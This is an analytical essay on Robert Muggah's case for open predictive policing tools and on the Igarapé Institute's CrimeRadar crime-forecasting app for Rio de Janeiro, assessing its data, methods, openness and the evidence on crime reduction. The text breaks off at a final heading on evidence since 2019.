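# Robert Muggah on Predictive Policing and the CrimeRadar Experiment

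## What crime forecasting is and why Muggah took it up

Robert Muggah is a political economist who works on urban violence and the technology that governments use against it. He co-founded the Igarapé Institute, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro that applies new technology to public security and drug policy in Latin America. He was directing its research when he wrote *Does Predictive Policing Work?* for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, in December 2016. He had already published two institute papers on related subjects, one with Gustavo Macedo Diniz in 2014 on preventing violence in Latin America with new technologies, and one with three co-authors in November 2016 on body cameras for police.

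Crime forecasting uses past records to estimate where and when crime is likely, or who is likely to commit it. Predictive policing is the use of such forecasts by police to decide where to patrol or whom to watch. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* (2026), the term caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working on the idea with federal officials. In 2013 the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, sorted the methods into four kinds, covering forecasts of crimes, of offenders and of victims, and attempts to match a past crime to a suspect, but in practice two families of methods emerged.

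Place-based tools forecast where and when crime will occur, and person-based tools forecast likely offenders or victims. *Future Crime*, a 2019 Igarapé Institute paper by Aguirre, Badran and Muggah, describes the data each type uses. A place-based tool may combine police reports with emergency calls, weather forecasts and the dates of large public events. A person-based tool often draws on arrest data, criminal records and social media profiles, along with age, gender and ethnicity, and produces a shortlist of people. *Future Crime* calls the person-based method "perhaps more controversial". Muggah's own projects have been place-based.

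### Hot spots, near-repeats and risky terrain

Place-based forecasting is possible because crime clusters. In *What happens when we can predict crimes before they happen?* (2017), Muggah wrote that roughly 80% of Rio's lethal violence occurred in less than 2% of its street blocks. Such small areas are called hot spots. The simplest forecast is a map of them, based on the assumption that crime will continue where it has happened before. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017), Reinhart and Greenhouse note that these maps are limited because they are static, while some hot spots appear and fade within weeks or months.

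Near-repeat victimization accounts for some of that movement. After a burglary, the risk rises for the same house and those nearby, then falls back over the following weeks or months. Burglars may be returning to streets they know, and a second gang shooting may be revenge for the first. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), Mohler, Short and colleagues plotted the time between pairs of burglaries within 200 metres of each other in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles, and found a spike in the first few days.

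Risk terrain modelling estimates the risk of crime from the features of a place. An analyst divides the city into a grid and uses regression to relate the number of crimes in each cell to features such as bars, bus stops and vacant buildings. A cell with a combination of features linked to crime scores high even if the police have never recorded a crime there.

These two approaches can explain the same pattern differently. If a street has two burglaries in a month, the first may have led to the second, which criminologists call boosting. Or the street may have poor lighting and easy escape routes, and would have had more burglaries than its neighbours anyway, which they call flagging. It is often impossible to tell which from crime records alone. Using simulations, Reinhart and Greenhouse showed that a model that leaves out near-repeats wrongly estimates the effects of local risk factors,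 and may even find an effect for a factor that has none. They also showed that a model without the local risk factors overstates how much one crime leads to others.

### The earthquake analogy

Muggah traces the mathematics of forecasting to seismology. Crime is like earthquakes, he writes, in that "built-in features of the environment strongly influence associated aftershocks", and he gives the example of a nightclub or street corner where past crimes affect the intensity and spread of later ones. This is a fair popular summary, though it runs together the two things that the seismologists' model keeps apart. In that model some earthquakes arise independently, at a rate that varies from place to place, and others are aftershocks of earlier ones. For crime, in a simple form, the equation is:

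$$R(p,t)=b(p)+\sum_{j} a(d_j,\,w_j)$$

Here $R(p,t)$ is the expected rate of crime at place $p$ and time $t$. The background rate $b(p)$ accounts for whatever makes the place chronically risky. Each earlier crime $j$ adds an amount $a$, which depends on its distance $d_j$ from the place and the time $w_j$ since it happened. In the usual versions of the model, this amount shrinks as either grows. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, explains that these models are called "self-exciting" because each event can raise the rate of further events. Epidemiologists use the same form to model infectious disease.

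In an example with invented numbers, a block has a background rate of 0.10 burglaries a week. A burglary on the block initially adds 0.20 to that rate, a burglary on the next block adds 0.10, and both additions halve every week. If the block had a burglary one week ago and the next block had one two weeks ago, the first now adds 0.10 and the second 0.025. The expected rate is therefore 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.225 burglaries a week, more than double the background. After five more weeks without a burglary, it would fall to about 0.104. A block across town with no recent burglaries but a background rate of 0.30 would rank above the first block today, so a commander with one spare patrol car would send it there.

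Mohler and colleagues fitted a model of this family to 5,376 burglaries that residents of the San Fernando Valley reported in 2004 and 2005. It attributed 706 of them, or 13.1%, to an earlier burglary and the rest to background. About 63% of the 706 were repeats at the same house. A burglary forecast for this part of Los Angeles would therefore depend mostly on long-standing differences between places, although Muggah describes crime as "contagious". The background term also helped in a test that flagged a tenth of the area each day. The areas flagged by the model contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries in 2005, against 547 for a hot-spot map that relied on recent crimes alone.

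PredPol, which became the most widely used forecasting product in the United States, borrowed the earthquake model. *Spatio-Temporal-Network Point Processes for Modeling Crime Events with Landmarks* (2024) extends the model to the street network, which makes sense because Mohler and colleagues had found that burglary risk spreads mainly along streets. The equation above represents the family of models Muggah describes, not CrimeRadar's published formula.

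### What Muggah wanted from it

Muggah built a forecasting tool partly in response to conditions in Rio. About 1,000 people a year were being murdered in the city of 6 million, and he thought residents had a poor idea of their own risk. Official statistics were hard to find and came out late, and the press led with its most sensational stories. By his figures, 81% of locals believed they were at risk of being murdered, while few knew that the murder rate had halved in a decade. He thought this "dangerous knowledge gap" led people to hire private guards, move into gated communities or buy guns.

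He also wanted to learn what the technology could do, at a time when police forces were adopting systems that outsiders could not examine. *Does Predictive Policing Work?* is about this second motive.

The first reason is that the tools were already spreading. Muggah says at least 60 police departments in the United States and Europe had begun to use them. He gives no source, but the number is plausible and may be low. *Stuck in a Pattern* (2016), a survey by the Washington advocacy group Upturn, found that at least 20 of the 50 largest US police forces had used such a system and at least 11 more were exploring one.

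It was also unclear whether the tools worked. Muggah mentions reported falls in burglary in California, but also a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that detected no significant effect and an assessment of Chicago's "heat list" of high-risk people that found it had saved no lives. He thought the results were hard to compare because departments, products and uses differed so much. He adds that an accurate forecast does not prevent a crime by itself, and that much depends on how the police respond to it.

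Secrecy was his third step and one reason for the ignorance. Vendors would not disclose their formulas or data, so "we don't know what's inside the black box" (a system that outsiders cannot inspect). In *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), the civil rights groups he cites, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 16 other organizations, described vendors who went further, seeking gag clauses or asking departments to pledge officers' time to resisting public records requests.

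"Black box" is a little too strong as a description of the whole market, though. Mohler and colleagues had published their mathematics in a statistics journal in 2011, and The Markup (2021), a news organization that investigates technology, describes PredPol's algorithm as open-source. Outsiders mostly lacked the companies' raw data. In 2016 the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. They found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac could find the problem because the code was open, which is the benefit Muggah hopes for. But open code did not fix the problem, because it lay in the police records. Muggah partly concedes this when he writes that forecasting is "meaningless without trustworthy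 information".

Muggah writes that predictive analytics are "here to stay" and that "we cannot simply wish them away". He therefore argues that communities should invest in open-source platforms that anyone can scrutinize and improve. He offers CrimeRadar as an example and expects tools like it to make proprietary systems less dominant. He also calls for independent audits in the future.

### From "here to stay" to "build better ones"

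Muggah's argument is weakest here because he goes straight from the futility of wishing the technology away to the case for openness, without discussing refusal. Even if a technology is here to stay, a particular city does not have to use it. A council can decline to buy it or a legislature can ban it, and neither is the same as wishing it away.

The groups Muggah quotes against predictive policing agree with him about secrecy, but they call transparency "necessary, but not by itself sufficient". Before anyone deploys a new system at scale, they want a public debate and an independent expert assessment of its statistical validity and effects. They treat "we still don't know" as a reason to wait, whereas Muggah treats it as a reason to build something people can study. They also object to what police use the forecasts for, which publishing the code of a patrol map does not address. They would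 rather use data to direct social services to people who need them, or to give early warning of officers likely to commit misconduct.

Three days after Muggah's article appeared, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Predictive Policing* (2016) demanded the abolition of police surveillance technology, arguing that attempts to reform it "only legitimize rather than resist this expansion". The coalition was answering Upturn, but the objection applies to Muggah at least as well, because a careful, open, well-meaning forecasting tool makes forecasting respectable. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers takes a milder position in its *Recommendations on Data-Driven Policing*, which holds that the law should prohibit a technology where governments and the affected communities agree that police should not use it.

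Muggah's best reply would be that one city's refusal does not stop another from buying predictive policing software, and that a public alternative is useful as long as cities keep buying it. The strength of this reply depends on how far the technology proved to be "here to stay", and after ten years the record is mixed. Refusal was possible, and some governments chose it. Chicago closed its heat list in 2019. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and in the same year Santa Cruz, the company's home town, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that forecast criminal behaviour by profiling individuals.

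The R Street Institute finds that standalone forecasting products have largely receded, but prediction has moved into broader police AI packages. For example, the police technology company SoundThinking took over the clients of PredPol's successor. In September 2026 Techdirt, a technology news site, relayed a 404 Media report that the US Border Patrol runs predictive policing units. The units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

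Muggah correctly predicted that crime forecasting would last. He also expected open tools to disrupt the market, but so far they haven't, and the R Street Institute sees a trend toward "consolidation and opacity". In the same review, however, the institute finds the strongest evidence for the more transparent methods, including risk terrain modelling, which is a good argument for open tools in a city that has already decided to use forecasts.

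CrimeRadar was also an odd example to use in support of the case. Most of the civil rights groups' complaints concern how police use forecasts to decide whom to stop and which neighbourhoods to patrol heavily. Muggah's institute made CrimeRadar for residents, so the app avoided many of those complaints but could hardly compete with PredPol, since a police department that wanted patrol software could not have used a free public map instead.

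## The CrimeRadar app for Rio de Janeiro

The Igarapé Institute launched the public CrimeRadar app in August 2016, during the Rio Olympics. It was free, ran on phones and desktop computers, and showed residents and tourists how risky a part of metropolitan Rio was likely to be at a given time. Muggah called it the world's first public-facing crime forecasting platform. TED Blog's *Forecasting crime in Rio de Janeiro, a new Marvel comic* (2016) reported plans to expand it worldwide.

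The Igarapé Institute conceived CrimeRadar, then gathered and checked the data, which it obtained through a deal with the Institute for Public Security, a state government agency. Via Science, a Boston data analytics firm, built the forecasting model. Mosaico, a local software firm, designed the interface and worked with Igarapé on the part of the app that showed past crime. *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, a 2019 case study from the UN telecommunications agency, ITU, describes this division of labour and shares whole passages with Igarapé's own *Future Crime*.

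CrimeRadar is easy to confuse with ISPGeo, a crime-mapping tool for police managers released the same month. The Institute for Public Security ran ISPGeo, and businessmen paid for it in partnership with the Igarapé Institute, according to Igarapé's *Partnership between three sectors enables criminal analysis tool to be a legacy* (2016).

### From police records to a coloured square

The forecast began with about 14 million crime events from January 2010 to March 2016, or about 6,100 a day. RioOnWatch's *The Importance and Challenges of Putting Favelas on the Map* (2016) reported that they came from 42 state police precincts, other government bodies and calls to 190, Rio's emergency number. Some may be duplicates, since a victim can phone 190 and then report the same robbery at a police station.

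Muggah explained the next steps in an August 2016 interview with the news site CityLab, which the sociology blog Legally Sociable quoted in *The first publicly available “pre-crime” map*. The team sorted the events into 812 categories and grouped these into three tiers, which it modelled separately. The top tier held violent crimes such as murder and armed assault, the middle tier held thefts and burglaries, and the bottom tier held "victimless" offences such as loitering and prostitution. The bottom tier is a doubtful measure of danger because few people report being victims of loitering, so records of it mostly show where officers were looking.

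The team also divided the map into squares of 250 by 250 metres. Muggah's 2017 article and RioOnWatch both misstate this as "250 square meters", and Via Science gives a "250-square meter radius", although a radius cannot be measured in square metres. Each square covers 62,500 square metres, enough for several city blocks, while 250 square metres is about the size of one large house. The difference matters because Muggah presents the size of the squares as a safeguard, along with the removal of victims' personal details, and squares the size of a house could have identified individual victims.

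Even the larger squares have too few murders for a model to forecast them separately from other crimes. The city of Rio covers about 1,200 square kilometres, or some 19,000 squares, and had about 1,000 murders a year, so the average square had one every 19 years. Grouping crimes into tiers gives a model more crimes per square to learn from. The model also accounted for adjacent squares, time periods and population. Population is hard to adjust for because a beach or business district holds far more people by day than live there. If the model counted only residents, it would have overstated the risk to each visitor in such places.

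The algorithm gave each square a risk score based on the time, place and type of past events. It then sorted the scores into ten groups of equal size and showed them as ratings from 1 to 10, coloured from green through yellow and orange to red.

The Igarapé Institute describes the result as relative crime risks "for the upcoming week". That description was too generous at launch, because the records stopped in March and the app came out in August. By then, most of the extra risk that follows a burglary or shooting (the aftershocks in the earthquake model) would have faded. The first forecasts could therefore reflect little more than the background rate, which consists of lasting differences between places and regular weekly and yearly patterns.

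The partners may have added records later. CitiesToBe's *Robert Muggah* (2018) gave the total as 16 million, and at the earlier rate of about 187,000 events a month, another two million would extend the data to early 2017. But *The apps that map violence* (Milhorance, 2018) still gave 14 million in April 2018, so the larger figure may just be imprecise.

Muggah also told CityLab that the app had "over an 85 percent accuracy of mirroring risk against actual events". The blogger at Legally Sociable was not sure whether that was good or bad, and it is impossible to tell without knowing how accuracy was defined. If a forecast counts as correct whenever a low-rated square has no crime in a given hour, 85% is poor. Most squares have no crime in most hours, so a map that rated every square low would probably do better. If the figure means that 85% of crimes happened in high-rated squares, how good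 it is depends on how many squares were rated high. Mohler and colleagues avoided this problem in Los Angeles by fixing the size of the flagged area in advance.

### What a user could learn from the colours

The "future" view showed the coloured map with icons along the bottom for the days of the week and times of day, much like a weather forecast. Users could search for an address and check it for the hour they planned to be there. The ITU case study describes the app as "one additional data point" for people deciding where to go.

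The ratings were relative. In a standard decile calculation, if there are $N$ scores and score $i$ is in position $r_i$, counting up from the lowest, its rating is:

$$D_i=\left\lceil \frac{10\,r_i}{N} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean "round up". The formula uses only the position, so the size of the score matters only because it affects the order.

Suppose ten squares have expected crimes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 25, 40 and 90 a month, and are rated 1 to 10 in that order. If crime halves everywhere, the order stays the same, so every square keeps its rating and colour. If crime halves only in the square with 40, that square falls to 20, below the square with 25, whose rating rises from 8 to 9 though nothing has changed there. A one-point difference in rating can also mean one extra crime a month, as between 1 and 2, or fifty, as between 9 and 10.

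A map of deciles cannot show residents a long fall in murders, which is a serious limitation for an app that Muggah built partly to correct exaggerated fears. If the team recalculated the deciles with each update, the map would have shown as much red in Rio's safest year as in its worst.

The "past" view was more useful here because it showed the types and frequency of recorded crimes in each square. Users could filter it by time of year and type of crime, including intentional homicide, killings by police, violent assault and robbery leading to death. But it covered only the previous 12 months, so users could not see the long decline there either.

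### Patterns in the records

Muggah reported several patterns in five years of the data. Crime peaked at four in the afternoon, with late-night peaks only on Fridays and Saturdays. Events were most frequent on Mondays and in March, and least frequent on Sundays and in June. In some neighbourhoods, the number of reported crimes varied forty-fold within a week.

These are patterns in what people reported and police recorded, which may differ from the patterns of crime. For example, someone whose bicycle is stolen over the weekend might not report it until Monday, which could raise Monday's total even if no more crimes happen that day.

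His figure of 80% of lethal violence in under 2% of street blocks also needs care, because it could hold even if every block were equally dangerous. Rare events look concentrated even when they are random. If a city had 50,000 street blocks and 1,000 murders in a year, each on a different block, 80% of the murders would have taken place on 800 blocks, or 1.6% of the total.

The period the figure covers makes a large difference. Over six years, the same city would have 6,000 murders, and if they were scattered at random, 80% of them would fall in about 9% of the blocks. A figure under 2% would be good evidence of real hot spots. Muggah mentions his figure just after describing the 12 months of data in the "past" view, which suggests it covers the shorter period, though he doesn't say so. The most useful test for a forecaster is whether the blocks that had murders one year have more than their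 share of murders the next.

### The missing favelas

Many of the largest favelas were not on CrimeRadar, including Maré, which has well over 100,000 residents, and Alemão. Both had suffered high levels of police violence. Muggah said the data from these areas were "often unreliable and subject to high levels of volatility". Colin Gounden, the chief executive of Via Science, told WIRED that the partners would like to fill the gaps but needed better data collection and reporting. He also said they had no plans to use crowdsourced reports, because of doubts about their reliability.

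The partners had good reason to distrust the data. Many crimes in Rio go unreported, and RioOnWatch adds that police officers are known for tampering with crime scenes and mislabelling crimes in their reports, often to cover up human rights abuses. Leaving the favelas uncoloured was better than including them, because a place where people avoid the police might have appeared green and misled visitors into thinking it was safe, while another might have appeared red because of frequent police raids.

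But a gap on a crime map could mean that nothing happens there, that nobody knows what happens there, or that the place is too dangerous to rate. In August 2016, shortly before the launch, a police officer from the distant state of Roraima was fatally shot after he and a colleague entered part of Maré by mistake. A blank area would not have warned a stranger in his position unless the app clearly explained it. The app also gave residents of Maré no help in planning their journeys. Google had removed many favela names from its maps of Rio in 2013, reportedly at the request of the city government and tourism companies, and RioOnWatch saw CrimeRadar's omission as one more exclusion from the "official" geography of the city.

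The gaps also weaken one of Muggah's main findings. He hoped the app would show that crime was not necessarily concentrated in favelas or poor areas, and he reported that several middle- and upper-income neighbourhoods had comparatively high risks. That may well be true, but the map omits many of the largest favelas, so it cannot show how their risks compare with those of Copacabana. It can only show that some richer areas are riskier than the other places on the map.

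Gounden's doubts about crowdsourcing were reasonable, but other groups in Rio found ways to address them. By 2018, as Milhorance reported, the app Onde Tem Tiroteio ("Where the Shootouts Are") was receiving 80 to 100 alerts a day. Its volunteers checked them with 2,000 people they considered reliable, and published only about a tenth. Fogo Cruzado ("Crossfire"), which Amnesty International set up, compared reports from residents, journalists and police officers. The results were still imperfect, since Fogo Cruzado counted an average of 16 shootouts a day in Greater Rio while Onde Tem Tiroteio counted 14 in the whole state, a larger area. Even so, the apps gave people in places such as Vigário Geral, a poor neighbourhood where rival drug gangs were fighting, something to check before they went out. Muggah said the two apps filled gaps in public knowledge.

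### How open was it?

CrimeRadar does not seem to have been open source in the software sense, which means that anyone can read, change and reuse the code. Muggah nevertheless described it in 2017 as an "open-source crime prediction platform", and a year later CitiesToBe presented it as the first open-source predictive algorithm for crime.

*Future Crime*, which Muggah co-wrote, states that Via Science helped to create and test the app's formula using its "proprietary machine learning software architecture". Via Science's own account names the architecture, Focus, and describes how to use the app, but does not mention any published code. The company could have published the formula even if the tools used to build it were private, but neither *Future Crime* nor the company's account gives a formula or says where to find one. Muggah lists "more information on how the algorithm works" among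 the improvements users asked for.

The partners did publish the forecasts, a searchable record of recent crime and a general explanation of the method. This was an advance for Rio, and it may also explain why the app was described as open source. In the same article Muggah calls it "an open source of information", which is fair, but this sense of "open source" seems to have been confused with the software sense. The ITU case study has the same problem, because it contrasts CrimeRadar with forecasting tools whose methods "are not transparent" but describes Via Science's architecture as proprietary on the same page.

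Lum and Isaac could test PredPol's algorithm for bias themselves. A researcher who suspected a similar bias in CrimeRadar could look at the colours the app displayed but could not rerun the model. By the test Muggah applied to commercial vendors, his own app was in this respect more of a black box than PredPol, the best-known commercial product.

### Activists, scholars and Muggah's replies

The first public criticism came within days of the launch. On August 24, 2016, the activist Fransérgio Goulart published a Facebook post whose title translates as "The criminalization of the favelas comes from all sides!" That day, Nós por Nós, a group with an app for reporting police abuses, also posted that the Igarapé Institute had created an app that would expand criminalization.

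The accusation that CrimeRadar criminalizes favelas is understandable, even though its map leaves many of them out. Smaller favelas could still appear on it, and so could the streets around the large ones. Residents had also just had a similar argument over the navigation app Waze, which began that month to warn drivers when they entered any of 25 areas with a "risk of crime". One resident told the community news outlet Viva Rocinha that mapping one part of a city as dangerous and another as safe excludes people, an objection that applies to any public crime map, even an accurate one.

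Muggah's published replies deal with stigma in general rather than with these posts. The app showed uniform squares instead of named neighbourhoods and contained no information about perpetrators or victims. In 2017 he acknowledged "some important criticism" and argued that the app was driving a debate about how to publish crime data responsibly. The squares are only a small improvement on a list of dangerous neighbourhoods, since anyone who knows Rio can see which neighbourhood a red square is in.

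The fullest study of the app is *The Making of Crime Predictions* (2021) by Daniel Edler Duarte, a researcher at the University of São Paulo who wrote his 2019 doctoral thesis at King's College London on police technology in Rio. It follows the "chain of translations" that turned crime data into risk scores. The approach comes from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who studied how facts take shape through the everyday work of people and instruments. Duarte argues that each step, from collecting the data to presenting the scores, produces a new way of seeing crime and affects how people respond to it.

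CrimeRadar's steps fit this description well. An officer decides what to call an incident. Someone else assigns that category to a tier, so that loitering becomes a kind of risk. The team removes Maré because its records are poor, and the decile calculation turns a count of crimes into a rank. A different decision at any of these steps would have changed the map. The map can still be useful, because every crime statistic depends on such choices. But a critic should ask about more than the algorithm's accuracy, and publishing the code would have left much of the process hidden.

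Lobato and Santos make a broader objection to maps of this kind in *Lógicas de prevenção, legibilidade e intervenção*, arguing that treating crime as a set of risks to manage pushes structural causes such as inequality into the background. Duarte is more hopeful. In a later essay that does not discuss CrimeRadar, *Segurança pública na era do Big Data* (published under the name Edler, 2025), he warns that forecasts reproduce past patterns of policing, but he doesn't think governments have to abandon them. They could use a high score as a sign that an area needs better services, social assistance and jobs. Muggah had hoped for something similar in 2017, when he wrote that communities could use CrimeRadar to call for action and shape prevention. But because of the missing favelas, a government using the map to direct investment would have had no scores for some of the places that most needed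 it.

### The end of updates

The public app had no announced closing date. Milhorance described it as working in April 2018. In July 2019, Aguirre and colleagues wrote in a footnote to *Future Crime*, without giving a reason, that the website was still online but that the algorithm and data were "currently not being updated". Visitors saw a notice that the data and predictions were out of date.

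## The police version of CrimeRadar and the evidence on benefits

In 2018 the Igarapé Institute began developing a second version of CrimeRadar with the Military Police of Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil. Brazil's military police are state forces that patrol the streets, while the civil police investigate crimes. According to *Artificial intelligence can improve policing*, the institute's press release for *Future Crime*, the tool would help commanders plan operations and allocate officers. The police version needed stronger evidence than the public app because it could affect crime directly. Commanders could send officers to an area marked with a red square, while residents using the public app could only stay away from it.

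The Global Innovation Fund, which backs social innovations in developing countries, listed the project on a public aid register with dates from February 2019 to October 2021. Its entry, *CrimeRadar*, describes low-cost, open-source software. The size of the grant is unclear, because the entry shows a budget of zero, gives no value for any transaction and names an Igarapé body as the funder. The project's status was still "Implementation" in January 2023, more than a year after the end date.

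### From forecast to patrol

The Igarapé Institute describes a tool with three parts: a forecasting algorithm that estimates when and where a type of event is likely, a web dashboard that shows commanders how crime concentrates and where their patrols are, and a "social impact strategy" to reduce bias. The institute says it tests the algorithm for fairness, but its description does not include the test results or any accuracy figures.

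In the Portuguese version, Instituto Igarapé writes that the dashboard shows where officers should act, not where they are. A commander may feel he has to explain why he ignored such a recommendation, while he can use a map of patrols however he likes.

The institute also expects faster responses to emergencies, since patrols would already be near the places where calls are likely. This is easier to achieve than preventing crime, because it doesn't require the patrols to deter anyone.

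### The trial planned for 2020

Aguirre and colleagues announced that a randomized controlled trial would evaluate the tool in 2020. The trial would test how well the forecasts worked in planning patrol routes and scheduled operations, and would measure crime levels, displacement, average response times and public trust in the police.

Displacement happens when a patrol moves a robbery to a nearby street instead of preventing it. This would look like a success in a trial that counted crime only in the patrolled squares. Trust matters partly because people who lose confidence in the police may stop reporting crimes, which would lower recorded crime even if actual crime had not fallen.

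This was a good plan, though Aguirre and colleagues do not specify what the comparison units would use. If those units had no crime map, a good result might only show that any map of hot spots helps. To test what the algorithm added, researchers would have to give the comparison units an ordinary map of recent crimes.

No result from the trial appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the trial ever took place. Covid-19 may be the reason, since Instituto Igarapé's *Relatório Anual 2020* (2021) describes staff working remotely and on pandemic relief, including masks for Rio's police. In its *Relatório Anual 2021* (2022), the institute publicized an article in *Science*, to which Muggah had contributed, with evidence that community policing neither raised trust nor cut crime in the global South. Given that willingness to share disappointing findings, it would be unfair to assume that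 the institute buried a bad result from the trial.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the trial did not happen. In 2024 the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) announced what it called the first randomized experiment on hot-spot policing in Brazil, in Paraná, which borders Santa Catarina. According to IDB's *Policing in hot spots* (2024), more than 20 Brazilian forces responded to a call in 2022, and the bank selected seven, including the municipal guard of Florianópolis, the capital of Santa Catarina. The bank's staff probably knew of CrimeRadar, which had been a semifinalist in one of the bank's competitions. But they might not have counted a trial of forecasting software as a trial of hot-spot policing.

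### Where the 40% comes from

The Igarapé Institute writes on its page for the police tool that mapping and prediction systems can help police lower crime "by as much as 40%", cut fatalities by up to 10% and dramatically reduce response times. It names no source. The percentages match the upper estimates in *Smart cities*, a 2018 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The report also discusses response times.

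McKinsey estimates that assault, robbery, burglary and car theft could fall by 30 to 40% if a city deployed "a range of applications to their maximum effect". The applications it discusses include crime mapping, predictive policing, gunshot detection, smart surveillance and home security systems. The institute attributes the 40% to the first two, although it is the top of McKinsey's estimate for the full range. The figure is also a projection of what cities could achieve, not a measured fall in crime.

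The institute's researchers had already used a more suitable estimate from the same McKinsey report. Aguirre and colleagues cite it as showing that predictive policing alone reduces crimes by 9.7 to 11.1% and fatalities by 2.9 to 5%, depending on conditions in the city. Crime mapping might add to this, but the page's figure is still about four times the paper's.

The claim about deaths became less accurate in Portuguese. McKinsey Global Institute counts deaths from homicide, road traffic and fires together, but Instituto Igarapé promises up to 10% fewer homicides. In a city with 500 homicides, 400 road deaths and 100 fire deaths a year, a 10% cut in the total would save 100 lives, and all of them could be people whom an ambulance or fire engine reached sooner.

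### Impacts without measurements

The most sweeping claims are in an October 2019 ITU case study, which lists eight impacts that CrimeRadar "has had" in Rio. They include better safety and quality of life, more economic activity, more efficient policing, a better image for the city because of lower crime, and lower carbon dioxide emissions because police vehicles patrolled less.

The case study gives no figures for any of these and does not compare crime in Rio before and after the launch. Some of the claims also conflict with what the same authors wrote three months earlier. One claim is that CrimeRadar fed new crime data into Rio's public security system as they became available, but in July the authors had said that its data were out of date. Other claims are that it improved the deployment of Rio's police, but the 2016 app was for the public and the police version was still a prototype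 in another state. The claim about emissions also fails, because it depends on police having changed their patrols.

Directly below the list, the paper concedes that the global evidence is "comparatively mixed", including on whether crime prediction reduces crime. It adds that only statistical evaluations, such as randomized trials, can gauge the effects of crime prediction. CrimeRadar had not had one. The closest evidence from Rio was the user feedback Muggah mentioned in 2017, which could show whether people liked the app but not whether it made them safer.

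It is unclear who wrote the list. Aguirre, Badran and Muggah wrote the case study, and an adviser at the Smart Dubai Office revised it for a UN programme on smart cities. Some passages in the case study also appear in *Future Crime*, but the list does not, so it may date from the revision. But Muggah's name is on the document, and the only people it names under the interviews heading are the three authors and the editor.

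### Accurate forecasts and fewer crimes

A simple model shows how much depends on the police response, as Muggah had pointed out. The share of a city's crime that forecast-led patrols prevent is:

$$P = h \times v \times e \times (1-d)$$

Here $h$ is the share of crime that would otherwise happen in the flagged areas, and $v$ is the share of that crime in areas officers visit. Their presence prevents a share $e$ of the crime there, and a share $d$ of the prevented crime moves elsewhere. Better software mainly improves $h$.

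Suppose 30% of crime would occur in the flagged squares, officers cover half of it and prevent a fifth of what they cover, and a tenth of the prevented crime moves elsewhere. Total crime would then fall by 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 2.7%. Even if the software captured 60% of crime and officers visited every flagged square, patrols would have to prevent two-thirds of the crime in those squares and displace none of it to reduce total crime by 40%. That is a lot to expect from a patrol map, even allowing for arrests, which the model leaves out and which could prevent later crimes elsewhere.

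A pilot of PredPol by police in Kent, England, shows that officers may not act on many of the software's forecasts. Aguirre and colleagues report that 8.5% of crime occurred in the boxes PredPol flagged, compared with 5% for police analysts' predictions. By those figures, the software was 1.7 times as good as the analysts, but in their annex, which cites the force's own review, they put it at more than twice as good as intelligence-led methods and ten times as good as random patrolling. Officers visited an average of 25% of the boxes, and crime fell by 4%.

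The forecasts probably did not cause all of this fall. If the 8.5% applies to the pilot and the visited boxes were typical, those boxes would have had about 2% of the area's crime, so preventing every crime in them could not have cut the total by 4%. Officers may have chosen the busiest boxes or deterred crime nearby, but the review had no randomized comparison to separate these effects from an ordinary fall in crime.

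Accuracy also depends on the type of crime. In London, the Metropolitan Police's algorithm had hit rates of 0 to 5% for burglary but 13 to 54% for theft from the person, according to an evaluation that ITU summarizes. A plausible reason is that pickpockets need crowds, and crowds gather in the same places. A single accuracy figure, such as the 85% Muggah gave for the public app, doesn't show these differences.

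### What the evaluations found

The annex to *Future Crime* lists 13 evaluations and reports, but only two of them are randomized trials. The first is the 2012 Shreveport trial that Muggah had cited, which used a model the police department had built itself. Researchers grouped the districts and randomly chose which ones in each group would use the forecasts. RAND, which had no product to sell, ran the evaluation and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in those districts than in the others. However, the trial compared a small number of whole districts, so it could have missed a small benefit.

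The second trial tested PredPol in Los Angeles and found that crime fell by an average of 7.4% "as a function of patrol time", meaning that the estimate relates crime to the time officers spent on patrol. Aguirre and colleagues note that PredPol's founders ran this trial. They also report that property crime in the Foothill area fell by 12% from the year before, while it rose by 0.5% in neighbouring districts. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because the areas may have differed in other ways.

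The annex's references need checking. The one for Shreveport leads to a study of Chicago, and the one for Los Angeles leads to Mohler and colleagues' burglary paper, which tested forecasts only against past records. The 7.4% figure seems to come from a 2015 study described by the R Street Institute, in which the software also outperformed analysts' hot-spot maps. A police force that already maps crime needs that comparison. But several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, so the result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. It does not necessarily contradict the Shreveport trial, which could have missed an effect of 7%.

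The study of Chicago's "heat list" was quasi-experimental: researchers looked for a suitable comparison group instead of assigning people at random. Being on the list did not make people less likely to be shot, but it was associated with more arrests for shootings, possibly because officers used the list to find suspects. The programme's failure to protect people does not show that the list misidentified those at risk. The study has little bearing on a patrol map like CrimeRadar.

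One of the better positive results comes from Milan, where a "quasi-random" evaluation of KeyCrime software found 18% fewer robberies and a higher share of cases solved. This suggests that the software worked at least partly by helping police catch robbers. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Institute found moderate effects on burglary.

Some of the largest numbers come from four entries that the annex labels "no evaluation". Richmond, Virginia, reported 32% fewer murders, and La Plata, Argentina, reported 40% less crime in its hot spots. Crime in hot spots often falls without any intervention, because police choose these places when crime is unusually high. In the invented example of a block with recent burglaries, the expected rate fell from 0.225 to 0.104 a week as the effect of those burglaries faded. If police had started patrolling at the peak, they would have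 seen a 54% fall and might have credited the patrols.

The same problem could affect a more recent claim from Brazil. *Crime Nabi*, a UN Development Programme profile of another forecasting tool, credits patrols using the tool with a 69% reduction in crime in targeted areas of Belo Horizonte. It also reports that areas using the tool had about twice the deterrent effect of areas without it, but this comparison is informative only if the two sets of areas were similar to begin with.

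### Evidence since 2019

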